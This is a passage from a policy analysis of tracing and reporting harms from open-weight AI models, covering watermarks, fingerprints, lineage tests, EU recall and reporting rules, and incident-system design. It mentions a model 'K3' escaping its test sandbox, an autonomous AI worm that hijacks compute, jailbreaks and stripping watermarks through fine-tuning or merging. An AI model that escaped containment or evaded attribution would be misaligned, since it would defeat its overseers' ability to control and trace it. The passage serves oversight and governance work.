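Anyone who holds the weights can skip the step that raises the scores, so researchers have tried building the watermark into the weights. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the model's last layer, which produces the scores. The new layer sorts contexts by meaning and favours a different green list for each group, so a paraphrased sentence tends to favour the same tokens. The developer publishes this version and keeps the original last layer private. To test a text of T tokens, the developer calculates

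(1/T) × Σ log(probability of each token under the published model ÷ its probability under the original).

A high result suggests that the published model wrote the text.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (February 2025) lists the changes that a watermark in an open-weight model has to survive: compression, pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging (combining the weights of several models) and fine-tuning. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) tested two older watermarks. A model learns the first by imitating a watermarked model. The second, GaussMark, adds small random changes to the weights. The table gives the share of watermarked texts that each detector caught when set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked texts.

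| Change | Watermark | Share detected | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | OpenStamp | Nearly 100% | Bakshi and colleagues |
| Compression to 4 or 8 bits per weight | OpenStamp | 100% | Bakshi and colleagues |
| Another model paraphrases the text | OpenStamp | 79% to 91% | Bakshi and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions, then writing news text | OpenStamp | 100% | Bakshi and colleagues |
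| The same fine-tuning, then answering instructions | OpenStamp | 70% | Bakshi and colleagues |
| The same fine-tuning, then answering instructions | Learned by imitation | 9% | Bakshi and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on German or mathematics, then writing in that field | Learned by imitation | 15% to 25%, down from about 98% | Scharff and colleagues |
| The same fine-tuning, then writing on other subjects | Learned by imitation | 28% to 40% | Scharff and colleagues |
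| Half-and-half merge with the unmarked original | GaussMark | 34%, down from 89% | Scharff and colleagues |

Compressing a model does little damage to its watermark, but fine-tuning or merging it can do a lot. After fine-tuning, Bakshi and colleagues still detected the imitation watermark in 95% of news texts, far more than Scharff and colleagues found outside the fine-tuned field, but the two teams used different models and training data. Merging takes little compute and is popular. Hugging Face has more than 40,000 merged models, and their makers may have removed a watermark unintentionally. To help watermarks survive merging, Scharff and colleagues simulate merges while training the watermark into the model. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average compared with the standard approach.

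Even with a 1% false positive rate, many flagged texts will be false alarms if few of the texts checked come from the model. Suppose an authority checks 10,000 suspicious messages, and 100 of them come from a fine-tuned copy of a watermarked model. A detector that catches 70% of these would flag 70 of them and 99 of the other 9,900, so a flagged message would have only a 41% chance of coming from the model. One flagged message might not meet the EU Code's standard of "reasonable likelihood", but several from the same attacker probably would. An attacker could also try to imitate another developer's watermark, which researchers call spoofing.

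Watermarks also need enough text to be detected. Bakshi and colleagues tested passages of 200 tokens, a reasonable length for a phishing email, but an intrusion may leave behind only a few short commands. Scharff and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics made their model's answers more predictable and so harder to watermark. Commands are probably hard to watermark for the same reason, since there are few ways to write one that works.

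The biggest limitation is that a developer has to add the watermark before release. OpenStamp doesn't work once a model's original weights are public, so it can't be used for Kimi K3. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025, and of several image and video models often used for deepfakes. None of the reports mentioned any technique for tracing the model. Some developers may use one without saying so, but a victim who doesn't know about a watermark won't ask anyone to check for it.

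### Tracing text to a training run

Kuditipudi and colleagues found a way to trace text to a model without using a watermark. Developers normally shuffle their training data, and examples from late in training leave slightly stronger traces in the model than earlier ones. If a text reflects the order of one developer's training data, the model that produced it very probably descends from that training run. Text from an unrelated model would show no such pattern because the order was random, so a tester can calculate the chance of a false match, which most AI-text detectors don't allow.

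The test has two versions for investigators who have only text. The one that takes less computation looks for overlaps between the text and the training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens, roughly the length of a few novels. The other needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat the last part of the training run several times with the data in a different order. If that part is the final 1% of a run that took 10^25 operations, each repeat would take 10^23, which is the European Commission's rule of thumb for training a whole general-purpose model. A developer might do this after a mass-casualty attack, but probably not for every phishing email.

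The test also needs the order of the training data, which few open-weight developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues used research models whose developers had published it. Those models had between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, while K3 has 2.8 trillion. An outside investigator could run the test on K3 only if Moonshot handed over its training records.

### Questioning a running copy

Sometimes investigators can send prompts to the suspect model, for instance when a company sells a chatbot under its own name or the police find an attacker's server still running. Researchers describe two ways to identify a model from its replies. A developer can implant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a particular odd reply to a secret prompt, or a tester can compare the suspect's ordinary answers with those of known models.

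The evidence on implanted fingerprints is contradictory. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made a version of an older method called IF unreliable and that merging quickly erased it. *DNF* (2026) reports that IF still worked every time after fine-tuning and held up well in merges. Both papers also report good results for their own fingerprints. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which proposes another method, found that its fingerprints survived compression and that most survived fine-tuning. A regulator would want a comparison by someone with no method to promote before relying on any of these methods.

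Comparing ordinary answers looks more useful, partly because it works on models that are already public. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) re-ran an earlier test of this kind on models from Hugging Face. The test found 146 of 160 true pairs of base model and descendant, and raised one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons of unrelated models. Kuditipudi and colleagues' training-order test also did well on models of 1 billion to 12 billion parameters when they could query the suspect model. For all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models tested, the chance of a false match was at most about one in 100 million.

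A merged model can have several parents, so a test that names only one can miss the others. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that produces a short list of likely relatives and limits how often the list omits a true one. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the list included both 96% of the time and named 2.1 models on average. An authority that received such a list would have about two developers to contact instead of 50.

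These results mostly come from models whose makers were not trying to hide anything. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's written replies, but it assumes that whoever runs the model does not know the test prompts and is not adapting to them. That assumption is reasonable for a company that renamed a Chinese model to make its product look home-grown, but less so for a criminal, who could make the model refuse unfamiliar prompts or switch the server off.

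*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) notes that the owner of the base model typically runs such a test. But if the base model's weights are open, anyone can download it and compare its answers with the suspect model's, so a regulator could test a renamed product without help from Moonshot or the company selling it. Open release makes attribution easier here, because an outsider could not examine a closed model's weights for comparison.

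### Examining the weights file

A weights file is the most useful evidence for investigators. They would start with its hash. If the hash matches that of a file on a public repository, they know the exact version, as the Danish haulage company did with its attacker's fine-tune. But an attacker can prevent a match by training the model a little more, which changes the hash.

Investigators can then compare the model's internals with those of models it may be related to. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tests several such fingerprints. Its own method, which follows how a model processes its input, gave near-maximum similarity scores for every fine-tuned version and was stable under pruning. Two methods that compare the weights directly gave clearly lower scores for some fine-tuned models, so extensive retraining can make the relationship harder to detect.

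These comparisons show that two models are related but not which came first. This matters if the attacker's file resembles a fine-tune on a public repository, because the attacker may have built on that fine-tune or both models may have started from the same base. Li and colleagues find the order by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose two people fine-tune the same base model for different purposes. The changes that turn the base into each fine-tune usually have little in common. But changing one fine-tune into either the base or the other fine-tune involves undoing the first person's training, so those two sets of changes overlap.

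Li and colleagues measure the overlap as the cosine of the angle between the two routes. A cosine of 0 means that they have nothing in common, and 1 means that they point the same way. If both fine-tunes changed the base by the same amount and in completely unrelated directions, the overlap would be 0 seen from the base and

1 / √2 ≈ 0.71

seen from either fine-tune. Given a parent and its child, the one with the lower overlap should be the parent. In tests on 176 models from 16 families, this rule was right 95.3% of the time. The method was weaker at telling a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, so it would quite often get the attacker's starting point wrong.

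Li and colleagues' whole evaluation, on models of ordinary size, took about eight hours on one graphics card. K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would need far more computing. The main weakness is that they checked their results against the family relationships that uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, and an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin won't declare it correctly.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to rebuild models' family trees without their weights, using the probabilities each model assigns to chosen texts. It tests this on 25 trees, far fewer than a real repository contains. Casper and colleagues estimate that charting all of Hugging Face with existing methods would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. They also list merged models, distilled models and deliberate hiding of a model's origin as unsolved problems. Investigators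 can therefore realistically place one suspect file among a few candidates, but nobody can keep a complete map for them to search.

### What the public record preserves

Investigators would need fewer of these tests if uploaders recorded where their models came from. For *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026), Xu, Ye and colleagues collected data in October 2025 on 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face and found 1,033,781 links between a model and one it was made from. At least 1.1 million of the models therefore had no recorded parent. Many will be originals, but some are probably derivatives whose uploaders never said so.

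Xu and colleagues then tracked how often licence restrictions on harmful uses still appeared further down the family trees. They started from 1,916 original models with such restrictions and traced 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. A fine-tune of the original is one step away, and a compressed copy of that fine-tune is two. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps.

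Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public evidence was good enough to tell which restrictions applied. A model failed if its own licence information was missing, or if its ancestors' information was missing or contradictory. By this stricter standard, 38% of models passed after one step. The share was sometimes above half between steps two and four, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. They call step seven the "governance horizon", the first step at which at least 80% of models fail.

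This study measures documentation and does not test whether weights can be traced. A model that has lost its licence text may still be easy to match to its base model by comparing their answers. The study also relies mainly on what uploaders declare, so it cannot count derivatives whose uploaders hide their origin or derivatives that nobody has published. But it suggests that a repository's incident report could have large gaps if it relied on those declarations.

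The problem is smaller for Python software packages. Each package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form, and Xu and colleagues found that licence restrictions weakened over the first two steps, then roughly levelled off. In their simulations of rules for Hugging Face, making models inherit their parents' restrictions barely helped when the site enforced the rule for half of the models with missing information, because many family trees have no clear licence at the top. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with a strict default where there was nothing to inherit, worked better, extending the horizon from seven steps to an average of 8.5 at 50% enforcement and almost 20 at 75%.

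A repository could apply the same idea to attribution by requiring uploaders to give the hash of the model they started from. Uploaders could automate this step, and investigators could then search a record of which models were derived from which. An uploader could lie, but the repository could detect some of the lies by comparing the uploaded file with the file of the claimed original.

### Attacks that no developer or host would see

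The University of Toronto's computer worm, which uses freely available AI models to spread from one machine to the next, shows how little evidence might reach any company. The university's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* says the work took place in a secure, isolated lab. Goldman (2026) reports in *A new AI-powered computer worm* that the worm needed no human help and exploited almost 75% of a simulated company network within a week.

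The worm could also take over computing power on the machines it reached. An attack like this would need no developer account, inference host or rented server, so no developer, host or cloud company would have logs, prompts or customer records to check. This weakens the argument that people who run large models have to rent machines from a company that could report them, although the largest models would still be hard to run on ordinary office computers.

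The experiment took place on a simulated network, so it doesn't show that criminals are doing this, but it does show that the evidence would be on the victims' own machines if they were. A model that runs on a hijacked computer has to be there in some form, so the victim might have the weights file, which would be the best evidence. But companies under attack want to get back to work, and the quickest way is often to wipe the affected machines. Investigators would have a much better chance of identifying the model if the victim first saved a copy of one infected disk.

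### Who can make each inference

| Actor | That AI was involved | Which base model | Which version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer or its supplier | Yes, for its own system | Yes, unless a supplier has hidden it | Yes, if it keeps the file or its hash |
| Inference host | Yes, for its own customers | Yes | Yes |
| Weight repository | Only if somebody tells it | Yes, if the uploader declared it correctly | Yes, if somebody supplies a matching hash |
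| Original developer | Only if somebody tells it | Often, given text, a running copy or the file | Sometimes, given the file |
| Victim of an attack | Sometimes, from the pattern of activity | Rarely without help | Only if the attacker left the file behind |
| Public testing body | Only if somebody tells it | Often, given a running copy or the file | Sometimes, given the file |

Requiring whoever runs the model to report works best for accidents. A deployer or supplier that keeps a record of the file it used can make all three inferences without any of the methods above, and a law could require such records at almost no cost. But tracing technology does not make this approach more workable when the person running the model is a criminal.

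An inference host can identify the model equally well when something happens on its own machines, because it knows which file it loaded. A repository is in a weaker position because it can match an unaltered file but may not recognise one that an attacker retrained after downloading it. The Toronto worm would bypass both kinds of host, at least once the attacker had the model. The case for relying on hosts is therefore strongest for ordinary misuse by people who take few precautions, which may well be most misuse.

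The evidence suggests that the original developer is poorly placed to report first, because it rarely learns of an incident before somebody else does. But it may be the only party that can complete the attribution, because it holds the watermark key or the order of the training data. Requiring developers to answer an authority's attribution requests by a deadline would therefore be more useful than expecting them to detect incidents. The authority would need a way to check the answers, since a developer would have an interest in denying that the model was its own. The incentive not to look for incidents is also a reason for developers not to add a watermark.

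Public bodies could provide that check. For an open-weight model, the tests that compare answers or weights need no secrets from the developer, so an institute such as AISI could keep copies of the main base models and run the tests for victims who could not run them themselves. This supports the view that governments should collect reports, but the institute would also need a running copy of the suspect model or its weights file, and a voluntary system cannot require a victim, a host or the police to send one. If the institute receives only a few commands from a server log, it will probably have to record the model as unknown.

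## What a report can achieve when the model cannot be recalled

An authority that learns of a dangerous model will usually want it off the market. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). This is close to an order, because the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply (European Commission, *Article 101*).

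The Act does not define recall or withdrawal for models, because the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* cover only AI systems. A recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return to the provider, its removal from service or its disabling, once deployers have it. A withdrawal is any measure aiming to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. If the Commission applied these definitions to models, an open-weight developer could post a notice asking people to delete the weights and argue that this was a recall even if nobody complied, since the definition requires only the aim.

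The developer of an open-weight model can restrict its own service and withdraw the model from its official page. It can ask the deployers it knows about to stop using their copies, but it cannot disable those copies. Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission could not use it to make a repository remove a model or a volunteer take down a re-uploaded copy.

The Commission can also request other mitigation measures, but only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. An incident report could prompt that evaluation but not replace it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and have the provider switch off logging that could track the tests. Open weights make the evaluation easier to start because the Commission can download the model.

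The same regulation allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must first make a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act, so an alarming report is not enough by itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, two weeks after Moonshot published K3's weights. For a future model, an interim order could work if it came while the developer still offered the model only through its own service, as Moonshot did with K3 for 11 days. Once the weights are public, the same order would stop only one distributor.

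### Five uses of a report

Tse and colleagues accept that if a released model proves unacceptably dangerous, mitigation must shift to "ecosystem-level responses". The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) stresses getting usable information to the right people in time. For an open-weight model, who those people are depends on what the authority wants to do. The times below are rough estimates of how long the information would stay useful, not legal deadlines.

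| Use of the report | Information needed | Who is likely to have it | Useful within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn deployers and likely targets | The fault or method of attack, and signs to look for | Deployers, victims, inference hosts | Hours or days |
| Ask hosts to delist a model | The file's hash and evidence linking it to harm | Victims' investigators, repositories | Days |
| Get a corrected version to deployers | Inputs and outputs that reproduce the fault | Deployers and their suppliers | Weeks |
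| Strengthen defences | What the attacker targeted and which methods worked | Victims, public testing bodies | Days for an urgent patch, months for larger changes |
| Demand more before the next release | The cause, and why earlier tests missed it | The original developer | The time left before that release |

The main difficulty with warning deployers is finding them, because nobody has a list of everyone who runs an open-weight model, as a closed provider has of its customers. An authority would have to reach them through hospital regulators, national cybersecurity teams and trade bodies, or ask a repository to message the accounts that downloaded the model. Warning likely targets is easier because they do not need to know which model the attacker used. A bank can search its logs for an intruder's methods whether the intruder used K3 or another model.

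Delisting achieves most when few people have the file. The fine-tune in the Danish haulage example had 4,100 downloads in about three months, or some 45 a day, so a week's delay would add about 300. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 3 million downloads a month, so a week's delay would add

3,000,000 × 7/30 = 700,000.

Many of those downloads may be automated systems fetching the same files again, but most people who want such a popular model probably already have it. Delisting would therefore do more to protect new users than to keep the model from people who would misuse it. The authority also needs the host's cooperation, unless another law makes the content illegal.

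A corrected version of the model helps mainly after accidents. If a triage tool underestimates how urgently patients with sepsis need care, the hospital and its supplier want a fix, and the developer can prepare one once it has examples of the failure with the patients' names removed. Before installing the new weights, the supplier would have to check that they don't make the tool worse at something else.

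Stronger defences are the most useful response to people who already have the weights and intend to misuse them. If a report shows that a model helped an attacker exploit a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software, the software's maker can fix the flaw, and the fix works whichever model the next attacker uses. For biological misuse, Tse and colleagues suggest requiring companies that make DNA to check the sequences customers order. These checks would work whether the customer had used an open-weight model, a closed model or a textbook.

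A report can be valuable even if it doesn't identify the model, because some of these uses need much less attribution than others. A hospital can install the software patch without knowing which model the attacker used, but a repository has to know the exact file to delist it.

Stricter requirements before the next release depend most on the original developer. Tse and colleagues describe filtering hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, because users cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. By contrast, researchers have used fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples to undo leading methods of removing knowledge after training. Filtering also has limits, because a user can give the model the missing information and researchers do not yet know which training content produces which capabilities. Reports of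 real misuse could help with the second problem by showing what knowledge attackers relied on.

Before the Commission requests a measure under Article 93, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding. For an open-weight developer, a binding commitment to filter the next model's training data and repeat the failed test before release may be more useful than a recall notice.

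### How the EU handles flaws in distributed software

Software vulnerabilities are the closest comparison, because software makers have long dealt with faulty copies on other people's machines. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report serious security problems in products with digital elements, broadly software and connected devices. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027, but according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026), the reporting duties also cover products already on the market before that date, including those sold years ago.

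An actively exploited vulnerability triggers a report, as does a severe incident affecting the product's security, such as a break-in that compromises its integrity. For a vulnerability to count as actively exploited, the Act's text on EUR-Lex requires "reliable evidence" that an attacker has already used it against someone else's system. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines.

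| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective measure is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

A manufacturer files each report once, on a platform that ENISA set up. The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team, usually the one in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That team passes the report without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is available. In exceptional circumstances it can withhold the information on cybersecurity grounds, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

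Open-source projects get lighter treatment. GitHub's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers* (2024) says lawmakers created a category of "stewards", such as certain foundations that support a project without being its manufacturer. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy and report exploited vulnerabilities it learns of, but only to the extent that it helps develop the product. The Linux Foundation's *Step 3* guide adds that stewards must report severe incidents in the project's own IT systems, and that affected users should hear about these problems too. A foundation that runs a project's servers but writes none of its code would probably have to report a break-in on the servers and little else.

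Lawmakers could treat non-profit AI labs similarly, requiring them to report what they know in proportion to their involvement. This would not cover most hobbyists who upload fine-tunes, because a steward must be a legal person, such as a foundation or company.

It is unclear whether the Cyber Resilience Act already covers model weights. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says the Commission's guidance includes software that users obtain and run themselves, but not software they only access remotely. Downloaded weights fit the first description better than a closed model behind an API does. However, BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* quotes a definition of software as "computer code", and weights are numbers that code uses. The Act's lighter rules for open-source software also require openly shared source code, but many open-weight developers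 keep their training code private.

### Where patching stops helping

Suppose a hospital uses an agent built on an open-weight model, and a malicious web page can take control of the agent. This resembles an ordinary software vulnerability. The developer can report the flaw, authorities can warn other users, and the hospital will want to install a fix or a filter.

If an attacker instead uses the same model to break into the hospital, the model may have worked exactly as the attacker wanted, and the attacker has no reason to update their copy. The attack would probably not reveal a vulnerability in the model under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The weakness is in the hospital's software, so that software's maker would have to report it.

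The deadline for the final report would also work badly if lawmakers copied it for dangerous capabilities. A final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, but no measure can remove a capability from copies already distributed, so the report might never fall due. A strict reading of "resolved" in the EU Code of Practice creates the same problem. The deadline for severe incidents avoids it because it runs from the earlier notification, whether or not anyone has found a fix.

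A capability can become less dangerous without any change to the weights. If companies patch the software flaws that a model is good at exploiting, existing copies will break into fewer networks. But patches protect only the companies that install them, and a model that can search for flaws may find new ones.

### What nine industries suggest about choosing reporters

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, examines reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes a reporting system in terms of seven choices. The last column of the table below applies this framework to open-weight models.

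| Choice | Options | What open weights suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Separate channels for the two goals |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Many reporters, because each sees only part of an incident |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Tighter limits on sharing security details |
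| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses included, with outside testers able to report them |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Duties for companies that hold records, voluntary reports from others |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential or anonymous reports where people fear the consequences |
| What happens afterwards | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Quick sharing with whoever can warn users or repair targets |

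Pesticides may be the nearest match among the nine industries. They pass through a complicated distribution chain and can harm both the people who use them and consumers much further down the chain. The American reporting network involves farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments. Wei and Heim argue that AI may need similarly wide coverage, because knowledge of its harms can be just as scattered. Open-weight models add a complication, since someone along the chain may have altered them.

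A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Staff of the agency's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that others had also filed, so these secondary reporters filled gaps in known incidents about as often as they identified new ones. AI authorities should not expect 91% coverage, because a bird strike is much easier to recognise than which model an attacker used.

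In an emergency-room study, healthcare staff identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and hospital risk managers found some too. Deployers could likewise be the main reporters of accidents with open-weight models, with patients, suppliers and developers adding what they know. For attacks, the main reporters would more likely be victims and hosts. None of the four proposed reporters would be a good first choice for both accidents and attacks.

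Wei and Heim also found that few systems combine learning with accountability. A company is less likely to voluntarily report a mistake to an agency that can fine it. The published version of their paper, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, adds that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. Agencies without regulatory power tend to earn more trust, but they cannot force anyone to act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports for covered incidents, voluntary and public channels for the rest, and an independent agency to investigate significant cases.

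### Which of GovAI's proposals carry over

The research organisation GovAI published Zaheed Kara's brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* on 18 September 2026, after a summer of incidents with closed models. The brief notes that the public learned of these incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, breached firms and government testers, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. It criticises the EU's rules for not requiring independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons across the industry.

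The brief's proposal to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use applies to open-weight models with almost no changes, because at those stages the developer still has the logs and the only copies of the model. A report could also arrive in time to delay the release.

GovAI's proposal to include near misses is harder to apply after release, because a developer could report near misses on its own service but would not learn of most of those elsewhere. The rule would work better if testers such as Frontier could report directly to an authority that was required to read their reports.

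GovAI wants sufficiently serious incidents and near misses to be investigated independently, which may be easier with open weights. In the dispute over K3's escape, an investigator could have downloaded the same weights without Moonshot's permission and repeated the test, though Frontier would have had to share its prompts and sandbox settings. Repeating the test might have settled whether Frontier's set-up caused the escape, as AISI's representative maintained.

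GovAI also wants more reliable attribution of agents and clear rules on what data developers must preserve. For open models, a rule that covered only developers would miss much of the evidence. Developers could keep their tests and training records, but deployers and inference hosts would have to keep the model file's hash and enough records to reconstruct the event.

The brief recommends piloting safe harbours, which are legal protections that encourage early and candid reports. The Cyber Resilience Act has a limited version. Under a provision in OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*, a voluntary report must not impose additional obligations on the person who files it. A similar rule could reassure a small company that worries about taking on the provider's duties if it reports a fault in its fine-tune. The rule would not excuse negligence, so it would leave victims' claims intact.

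GovAI wants developers to plan how to fix failures and authorities to check that they do. With open weights, an authority could check the next version and the developer's own service, but not every old copy. Sharing lessons from failures also matters more, because other companies may have built products on the same weights.

### Duplicates, usable weaknesses and unread reports

Several parties will sometimes report the same event. The attack on the Danish haulage company could produce reports from the company, the repository, the cloud provider and the base model's developer. An authority that counted reports would record four attacks instead of one. The EU's software platform saves a manufacturer from filing the same report several times, but that alone would not merge reports from four organisations. A shared incident number and the file's hash would help the authority match them. The wildlife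 figures suggest that the authority should combine duplicates but keep the details from each, since the second report may contain information missing from the first.

Publishing the details of a report can do more damage when the model cannot be recalled. Software companies can often withhold the details of a flaw until a patch is ready, but weights that are already released may never get one. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* warns that full disclosure can enable others to repeat the misuse, and proposes giving different groups different information. If a particular prompt defeats K3's safeguards, for instance, AISI might need the exact wording, while a hospital needs to know only which filter to install.

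Keeping a jailbreak prompt secret protects less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because skilled users can remove the safeguards without the prompt. Secrecy still helps against the larger number of people who rely on tricks that others publish. Naming a dangerous fine-tune can also advertise it, so an authority could first send the file's hash to repositories, give them a day or two to act, and then publish a warning that describes the attack without identifying the file.

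Errors that endanger a deployer's own patients or customers, such as wrong drug doses, should instead be published quickly and widely. Wei and Heim make the same distinction, treating the sharing of information about safety hazards as critical to learning and the sharing of security vulnerabilities as a risk.

The remaining risk is that no agency acts on the reports. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argue that a government recipient needs secure systems, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be better recipients in their own fields than a single body that receives every report. They would also share safety information only with developers that contribute their own. This rewards participation, but if applied strictly,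 it would exclude a small open-weight lab that files nothing, and its model's users would not benefit from the warnings.

Staffing limits what reports can achieve. If an authority received 2,000 reports a year and spent one working day on each, it would need about nine people, each working 220 days a year, just for the first reading. It would need more to investigate, contact hosts and warn hospitals. In California, the law says officials must review developers' reports but not the public's, so the public's would probably be the first to go unread. An authority short of staff could ask for reports on fewer kinds of incident. It could also record what it did with each report, so that legislators could see whether it led to a warning or a fix.
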